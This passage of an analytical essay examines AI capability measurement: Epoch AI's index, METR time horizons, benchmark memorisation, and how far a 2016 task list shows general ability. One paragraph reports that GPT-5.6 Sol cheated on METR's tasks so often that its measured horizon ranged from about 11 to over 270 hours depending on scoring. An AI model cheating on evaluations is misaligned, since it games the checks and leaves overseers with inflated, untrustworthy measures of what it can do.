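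Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two underlying dimensions explain most of the variation. The first resembles the index, and the second, which the analyst named "Claudiness", combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

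Indices that combine different tests can therefore disagree. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1, while Epoch AI's index put Astra first, ahead of Fable and Sol. By November the two organisations agreed on the leader, since Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also placed Fable 5.2 first.

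Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. That figure reflects only the uncertainty in fitting the scores. It is based on the assumptions that there is one ability to measure and that Epoch AI's benchmarks are the right ones to measure it with. Astra's lead looks much less certain in both the software results and the rival index.

Defenders of the single number can reply that it works well in practice. Ho and colleagues chose it to see whether the simplest version would be informative, and they acknowledge that capabilities can't really be reduced to one number. Their predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These predictions were for scores already used in the fit, so the percentages are weaker evidence of how well the method would predict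 scores on new tests. Still, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, and a summary that captures this is useful even if it misses some specialised strengths.

### Rating what each question demands

Another approach starts with the questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a question can require, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular field, and had a language model rate each question on all of them. A model's results on the rated questions then give an ability profile, which shows how demanding a question can be on each scale before the model starts to fail. José Hernández-Orallo, whose work a reader of Grace's 2016 post had cited, was a coauthor.

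Suppose a chemistry question needs level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning, and a logic puzzle needs level 2 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. One model can handle level 5 knowledge and level 3 reasoning, and another can handle level 3 knowledge and level 5 reasoning. If each gets half the questions right on a mixed test, a single scale gives them the same ability and predicts the same chance of success on the chemistry question. Profiles that list knowledge and reasoning separately predict that the first model will answer it and the second probably won't.

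The team tried this with 15 language models and 63 tasks. Their ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learned directly from the questions' text, especially when the questions came from new tasks or benchmarks. Predicting results on unfamiliar material is a harder test than fitting existing scores.

A second advantage of the approach for lists of tasks is that a rater can judge a question's demands before anyone has tried it, whereas ordinary IRT can't place a question until someone has. But the results depend on the scales and the rater. A language model that misses a hidden difficulty will rate a hard question as easy, and if the 18 scales omit an ability that a task requires, such as hearing speech through noise, the profile will omit it too.

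### Questions that become easier

IRT treats a test's difficulty as fixed, but a test can become easier for newer AI systems because developers train them on web pages that may include its questions and answers. In the one-shot task, those pages may also include many pictures of the supposedly new object, as with the platypus.

Memorised answers can raise a score substantially. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a true ability of 145 should score 27%. If it has memorised the answers to half the questions, it will get all of those right and 27% of the rest, for a total of about 63%. Under the formula, that score implies an ability of about 153. The model appears to have gained eight points, more than half a year of progress at the recent rate, without getting any better at new questions. In practice, the error would be smaller because the estimate also uses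 the model's other results.

Developers can also tune models for particular tests without seeing the answers, and Epoch AI accepts that this may inflate some scores. It adds that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to do this more, so these models may be further behind the best closed ones than the index indicates. In response to the concern that companies publish only their flattering results, Epoch AI says that it runs many tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, whatever the outcome. This addresses selective reporting well but memorisation less well, because an independent tester who uses public questions will get the inflated score too.

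The trend would be roughly right if memorisation were equally common in every year, but it is too steep if memorisation has grown. Rebuilding the index from private tests alone could test whether the speed-up since 2024 remains, but there may be too few such tests to link all the models.

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, and scores that low give little idea of how far the models are from succeeding.

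### A scale without a natural zero or unit

Epoch AI stresses that the number 174 has no meaning by itself. Fable 5.2's 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's 150, but that doesn't make it 16% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The scores also change when new results arrive, because Epoch AI refits all of them together. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in Lee's article and 169 in the November newsletter. Artificial Analysis uses a different scale, on which the same model fell from 61 in September to about 57 in November, presumably because the tests behind the index had changed.

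According to a short profile titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because the internal and public results overlap so little.

Epoch AI does claim that differences are meaningful, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This has a precise sense. On any one benchmark, ten points always multiply the odds of success by the same amount, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. But nobody has to measure ability by the logarithm of the odds. If the discrimination is 1, one can replace each ability θ with A = e^θ and each difficulty b with B = e^b, and the formula becomes

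P = A / (A + B)

This version predicts exactly the same scores, so test results can't show that either scale is the true one. But abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second, so progress across three models that looked steady on the first scale looks rapidly accelerating on the second.

The apparent speed-up in progress in 2024, from 6 to 14 points a year, could reflect the choice of scale or a change in the kinds of test that researchers build. The choice of scale is a less likely explanation than it seems, because a smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't put a sharp corner in it, and Epoch AI's evidence is for a fairly sudden change around the arrival of reasoning models. With noisy scores, however, a corner and a gentle bend are hard to tell apart. Epoch AI also points out that progress also sped up in 2024 on a measure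 based on how long tasks take people, though by 40% rather than 90%. A change in the kinds of test could affect both measures, because researchers designed the tests behind each of them with current models in mind.

A value on the scale also does not indicate which jobs a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the organisation's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

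### Placing the 2016 tasks on such a scale

An index like Epoch AI's can't yet rank the 32 tasks on the AI Impacts list. It needs systems that have taken several of the tests, and no such systems exist for most of the list. A laundry robot, a StarCraft program and a speech recogniser have no tests in common, so one could move all the laundry scores up the scale by any amount without contradicting any evidence.

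General-purpose models are beginning to link some of the tests. Versions of Google's Gemini appear in the studies of both one-shot recognition and transcription, and the same models could take tests of essay writing and mathematics. If enough models did so under the same conditions, researchers could estimate the relative difficulty of those tasks. The physical tasks would still be separate, because a language model needs a robot to fold a shirt, and the result would depend on the robot as well.

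Human results could be used to put different tasks on one scale, since the same person can fold laundry, transcribe a recording and play StarCraft. But that scale would rank tasks by how hard they are for people, which can be very different from how hard they are for AI. AI already solves mathematics problems that few people could attempt, but it may still be unable to fold laundry, which most people can do.

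## Measuring difficulty by human working time

The simplest measure of how hard people find a task is how long it takes them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses these times to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model typically finishes several times faster than the person, and the time horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended.

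Human working time is a common scale for comparing very different models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) points out that ordinary benchmarks don't allow a meaningful comparison of GPT-2, from 2019, with o1, from 2024. A set of tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to days can measure models from the whole period.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120,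 or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of the people who checked the task.

The model then attempts each task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight attempts per task in the original study, and METR now makes six. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

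Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the logistic model of the previous section, with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from models' scores. METR can therefore place a task on the scale before any model has tried it.

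Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve that fits these results has h equal to one hour and β equal to 1, which means that the odds of success halve whenever the human time doubles. A second model might have the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve:

| Human time | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 0.6 |
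|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 22% |

The 80% horizon is 15 minutes for the first model and 6 minutes for the second. The second model is better at long tasks and worse at short ones, which the 50% horizon alone doesn't show.

A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks could mean that the model always succeeds on half of them, or that it succeeds on each of them half the time. In practice it is a mixture of the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

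The method also needs a rule about what counts as one task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. It reserves "long task" for work that can't easily be split, such as finding the faults in a complex system when each repair exposes new problems.

### Doubling times and the results of 2026

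The original study used 170 tasks. Horizons rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate they more than triple each year.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, removing some faulty ones and increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) thought these improvements justified "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". Using the new suite, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR then corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March. The fit now gives a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, which means growth of about sevenfold a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold.

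Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these horizons from METR's data file, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
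| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the suite can measure. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities.

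The other problem in June was cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with its standard setup, so its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. R&D World reports that the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The interval around the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible but can understate ability, because a model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly.

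On 20 November, METR published a new version of its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. This is close to what the earlier trend implied. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and horizons doubled every 129 days, the leading model in September would have had a horizon of nearly 40 hours.

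Growth at one company may be faster still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. However, the estimate isn't a measurement of time horizons. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the published evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

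If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with that index, doubling the index's rate of growth would halve the horizon's doubling time, from about four months to two. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, still close to four. But that trend is fitted to several years of public models, and a recent speed-up inside one company would take time to affect it, so both findings can be right.

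### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

In the table, the 80% horizons are between a tenth and a quarter as long as the 50% ones. Some gap would exist even if human time measured difficulty perfectly. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake for every minute a task takes a human. Its chance of finishing then falls as tasks get longer, and a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, about a third as long.

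The actual gaps are wider than that because tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so it presumably also failed on some much shorter ones. A model succeeds four times out of five only at lengths short enough that the tasks it consistently fails are rare.

The choice of probability can also change which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the intervals overlap so much that neither order is certain. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it should care more about the 80% horizon, and probably about one at a much higher probability.

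METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Extending the fitted curves to 99% would give an unreliable figure of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and about three minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If so, models are improving at every level of reliability, but the ratio between the horizons isn't shrinking.

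### Other domains and messier work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other domains but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude". A model with a ten-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of minutes, or even seconds, in other work.

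The software tasks are also cleaner than most software jobs because they are self-contained, come with complete instructions, and have answers that a program can check. The original study found that models did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that success rates were substantially lower when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

Clean tasks may overstate AI's abilities for another reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This training is easiest where software can check the answer, as it can on most of METR's tasks. METR therefore included work that depends on judgement in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations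 of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI and Google have published data on AI's use in their own work, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares with METR's trend. At 80% success, the horizons expected from the models' general ability are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If a model's expected horizon were 11 hours, its horizon on OpenAI's work would be about 20 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

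Naam's ratios need some caution because the longer horizons are estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, and the companies may define a task and a success differently from METR. But different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirty times, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. The horizon is better evidence of how fast models are improving at well-specified software tasks than of how much of a working day they can take over.

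### Recognition, transcription and voice acting

Human time is a poor measure of what makes the three main tasks on the 2016 list difficult. A person who has seen one picture of a platypus recognises another in under a second. Opus 4.6's curve implies a success rate above 99% on one-second tasks. Yet the newer models that Ogata and colleagues tested often confused a new species with others of its genus, as people might too. METR doesn't claim that a curve for software applies to pictures. The more basic problem is that the person answers quickly only because of years spent looking at animals, which aren't included in the measured time.

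Transcription time is proportional to the length of the recording. IBM's careful transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of telephone speech, so a ten-minute call would take them two hours or more and a full day of recordings would take weeks. But a day of recordings isn't harder to transcribe than a ten-minute call. A team could divide the recordings into short passages, so under METR's rule the job is a short task done many times.

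Noise makes transcription hard, and it affects accuracy more than working time. In Aldholmi's experiment, the students' accuracy fell sharply as the noise grew, even though they could replay the recordings as often as they liked. Nobody produces a perfect transcript under such conditions, so a tester using METR's method would have no successful attempts to time without first deciding how many errors to allow.

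Voice acting is a partial exception. A short announcement takes a professional a few minutes, including retakes, but many people couldn't match the result even if they practised all day. Because METR times only those who succeed, a task that requires rare talent but little time looks easy. Length does add difficulty when narrating a whole novel, because the performance has to stay consistent across chapters and separate readers can't simply take one each. A time horizon for narration could therefore be informative if someone found a reliable way to judge the result.

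The measure works best for tasks that skilled people can complete, that have a clear test of success, and that take long mainly because each step depends on earlier ones. Several of the tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 fit this description, including building a website that handles payments and replicating a machine learning study. Few of the original 32 do. For example, the fastest runners finish the 5 km race in under 13 minutes, and a shirt takes seconds to fold. At the other extreme, a long-standing open problem in mathematics has no human working time to measure until a person solves it.

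### Disputes over the human times and the curve

Even on suitable tasks, the result depends on whom METR times. Its contractors are skilled but new to each task, whereas professionals usually know their own code and their colleagues' habits. METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to a much shorter piece of work for someone who knows the project.

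Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gave up after six hours would have needed longer to finish, so counting only successful attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

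The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, horizons of one hour and four hours become two and eight, and the later model is still two doublings ahead. Only an error that varies with the length of the task would alter the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figure.

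Another complaint is that the suite has too few tasks of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. If a model passes half of 14 tasks, the margin of error on its success rate is about 26 percentage points either way. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR chose. The fitted curve also uses results on shorter and longer tasks, so the horizon isn't quite as uncertain as this suggests.

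METR responded to the shortage by adding longer tasks in January and again in November. Longer tasks are harder to time, since few people will spend days on one for an experiment. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite and relied on estimates for the others.

As a model passes more of the suite, its estimated horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. When it passes most of even the longest tasks, the point at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

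Critics sometimes also question the second curve, the exponential trend through the horizons of successive models. METR found that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and without one nobody can estimate from the data where the ceiling would be. That is a fair reason for not drawing such a curve, though it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

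### Forecasts of time horizons

Forecasts made early in 2026 were too low. On 14 January, when Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon, at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March. Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote in early March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours at least once, though it was reliable on only four.

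Mythos Preview's time horizon passed 15 hours in the spring, and the horizon of one working week reported in November is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range. The November result comes from a new task suite rather than the one she was forecasting, so the comparison is rough. In an informal poll, ten METR staff had put the chance of a horizon above 32 hours by the end of 2026 at only 29% on average.

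Cotra had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure a little in case recent growth was faster. Todd later blamed the same kind of compromise for his own low forecasts. Doubling every 129 days from Opus 4.5's time horizon would have given about 41 hours by the end of the year. But in January it was reasonable to doubt that the faster rate would last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending and developers could no longer increase that share so quickly. The November figures show no slowdown so far.

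## What a completed list says about general capability

AI appears to have done at least 12 of the 32 tasks on the 2016 list, and it may well do most of the others before long. Many people will then conclude that AI can do nearly anything, or soon will be able to. That conclusion would be reasonable if the list were representative of what people do, if each task had a fair test, and if one system could do all the tasks.

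Even if the 32 tasks were drawn at random from everything people do, the results would give only a rough estimate of general capability. If AI could do 28 of them, it could plausibly do anywhere from 71% to 96% of all tasks. If it could do all 32, as many as 9% of all tasks could still be beyond it. HLMI requires every task, so no list of this length could prove that AI had reached it, although a full score on a random sample would be strong evidence that AI could do most tasks.

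Generous rulings would weaken the evidence further. If each of the 28 "met" rulings had a 10% chance of being wrong, about three would probably be wrong.

### Which tasks are on the list

AI Impacts chose its tasks to suit a survey of researchers and didn't draw them at random. The labels that Grace and colleagues print beside their results make it easy to sort the original 32 into rough groups:

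| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 9 | Translation, factual questions, a best-selling novel |
| Games | 8 | Poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds |
| Mathematics, science and code | 5 | The Putnam competition, simple Python code |
| Sound and music | 4 | Transcription, reading aloud, a Top 40 song |
| Pictures and video | 3 | Recognising an object seen once |
| Robots | 3 | Folding laundry, building LEGO, the 5 km race |

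A quarter of the list concerns games, which hardly anyone plays for a living. Nothing on it resembles a long office project, such as planning a product launch over several months while colleagues change their minds. No task involves managing staff, negotiating with a supplier or looking after a patient. Grace preferred tasks close to narrow AI projects, which suited a forecasting survey but produced a poor sample.

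Choosing different subjects wouldn't fully solve this, because a milestone also needs a clear criterion for success. In a footnote to her August review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she chose her ten tasks for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, "which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems". Such tasks are probably easier partly because developers can often turn a clear criterion for success into a training reward, as they can for METR's software tasks.

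The resulting bias could be large. Suppose half of all tasks are easy to specify, and AI can do 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. It can then do 60% of all tasks. On a list of 28 easily specified tasks and four others, it would do about 26 of the 32, or more than 80%.

People would have to agree on what the sample should represent before they could correct it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that choose fields of work by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven, and that many tasks already can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is sensible given their aim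 of comparing expensive models, but a high score on GDPx would be weak evidence of how well a model does the work that most people do.

### Training for the test

Publishing a list can change what developers work on. Once customers and journalists compare scores on a test, a developer has a reason to build practice tasks in the same format and train on them. The model then gets better at the tested tasks, but it may improve much less on similar tasks that nobody tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high-school student specifically to do well on the SAT, the American university entrance exam.

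Developers can also gain by choosing which version of a model to enter. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, analyzed the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They found that extra training data in the Arena's style improves scores on tests derived from the Arena, and that developers who can swap versions privately may distort the ranking. If a company tries ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score by 10 points in either direction, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the first company on the Arena from the fourth.

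The 2016 list is less vulnerable to this, since no company advertises its score on it and the leading labs don't appear to be competing to master Angry Birds, one of its tasks. However, the survey's definition of "feasible" allows something similar, because a lab could in principle complete the list with 32 separate projects of less than a year, each producing a system that does only one task. A completed list would then show that labs can do most things they concentrate on for a year, provided somebody can describe the goal. That would be important, but it wouldn't mean that any machine could take on an unfamiliar task.

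Keeping some tasks secret can reveal whether developers trained for the test. An organiser could write 32 tasks, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If AI later did 14 of the 16 published tasks but 8 of the 16 secret ones, the difference would suggest that developers had trained for the published half. A gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in twenty, so a longer list would be better.

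### One system or many

The reader of Grace's 2016 post who cited José Hernández-Orallo thought that combining several tasks in one system might itself be a critical part of AI progress. The reader's example was a program that can both describe any YouTube video and summarise the themes of an unfamiliar song, which might take longer to build than two separate programs. The reader added that tasks and abilities lie on a spectrum, so success at one sufficiently open-ended task can also be evidence of a broad ability.

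The definition of HLMI refers to "unaided machines" in the plural, so it doesn't require a single system to do every task. But whether one system or many did the tasks greatly affects what we can infer about tasks that aren't on the list. AlphaStar's skill at StarCraft gave no reason to expect it to play poker or fold a shirt. If 32 tasks were done by 32 specialised programs, a thirty-third probably needs a new program. But a single program that does all 32, without special training for most of them, can probably do many others too.

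Experts once expected a single broad AI system to take longer to develop than a set of narrow systems that could do the same work. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for as well as a typical person. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within about 25 years if many narrow systems could share the work, and within about 33 years if a single broad system had to do it. For 99% of the tasks, the figures were about 50 and 56 years.

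The plain averages of the answers were much later than the combined forecasts. For 90% of tasks, the average was 61 years for a broad system and 65 years for AI systems collectively. That order makes no sense, because a broad system that could do 90% of tasks would also meet the condition for AI systems collectively. A few very distant dates probably distorted the averages, so the combined forecasts are a better guide to what respondents thought.

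Broad systems arrived sooner than this suggests. Language models could do many kinds of task early on, and newer versions have improved at most of them together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scores close to the maximum on hard tests of mathematics and puzzles, has also operated a computer, played Pokémon and used the 3D design program Blender in demonstrations. One current model could probably do most of the language, mathematics and programming tasks on the 2016 list, which makes success on them much better evidence of general ability than if ten separate programs had done them.

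No single system has come close to completing the whole list. A specialised program beat the poker champions, a humanoid robot ran the half-marathon, and many of the best results in transcription and voice acting come from systems built for speech. A general-purpose model could use such programs as tools. If the model finds the right program and works out how to operate it, that is good evidence that it could use other tools too. But if engineers connected the programs in advance, the combination may be limited to the tasks they planned for.

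A single model can also be less general than it looks. Its developers may have trained it on thousands of kinds of exercise, including some very similar to each task on the list. Its success might then come from many separate, well-practised skills rather than a general ability, and only an unfamiliar task would reveal the difference.

### Evidence for a general ability

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. If a single underlying ability explains this, a list can be informative even if its tasks aren't representative. Psychologists make a similar inference when they use a vocabulary test to help predict how well someone will reason.

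Factor analysis is the usual way to look for such an ability. In its simplest form, it treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the test:

score of model i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and eᵢⱼ covers everything else. If the scores are standardised and the eᵢⱼ terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose mathematics and programming each have a loading of 0.9, and clock reading has a loading of 0.3. Mathematics then has a correlation of 0.81 with programming but only 0.27 with clock reading. Knowing a model's mathematics score would help a lot in predicting its programming score but hardly at all in predicting whether it can read a clock.

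Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the test scores were positively correlated and shared a general factor. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted better than one. The Epoch Capabilities Index works reasonably well with a single ability, though it misses some specialised strengths. These findings support the limited inference that good results on a varied list are a reason to expect good results on similar tasks.

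However, a general factor can appear without a general ability. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but neither causes the other. Similarly, the models of 2026 beat those of 2023 at almost everything because developers gave them more computing power and better training. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tended to have higher general scores. The pattern is still useful for forecasting, since the next generation will probably be better at most unlisted tasks too, but it doesn't show that a model can do one task because it can do another.

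Correlations also measure the order of the models, not how high their scores are. If every model's score on an office-work test were a tenth of its score on a mathematics test, the correlation would be perfect, even though a model that got 90% in mathematics would get only 9% on the office work.

### Construct validity and uneven profiles

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. A transcription test that uses only clear recordings has poor construct validity as a measure of following speech in a crowded bar. The construct validity of a general capability test is much harder to judge, because people disagree about what general capability is. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers contest both intelligence and generality, the concepts behind artificial general intelligence (AGI).

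Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no finite collection of test items can represent ability in general. They compared influential benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. Their argument is a good objection to calling any list a complete measure of intelligence. It is less persuasive against using a list as evidence, because a limited sample can still be informative, as opinion polls show.

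One practical check of construct validity is whether success on the list predicts success on tasks someone else chose for other reasons. The results so far are very uneven. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Robots succeeded on 89.4% of tasks in a simulated test of handling objects but only 12% of real household tasks. These figures date from March 2026 or earlier, so current systems may do better.

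We can assume that a person who wins a mathematics Olympiad gold medal can also read a clock, because people with outstanding mathematical ability also pick up many ordinary abilities by growing up and going to school. Much of the appeal of tasks such as the Putnam competition or writing a best-selling novel comes from what success would imply about a person. A machine can acquire the impressive skill without the ordinary ones, so the same achievement implies much less about its general capability.

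Fixing one of these weaknesses would not show that a model had become more general. A developer could train a model on millions of generated pictures of clocks, and clock reading would soon stop being a good example, but this would show only that somebody had noticed that gap. A defender of the list could still reply that most such weaknesses are easy to fix, and this reply becomes stronger if testers find it harder and harder to think of new ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Jaggedness matters less when even the model's weakest abilities are good enough for the work in question.

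### Defining AGI by a list of abilities

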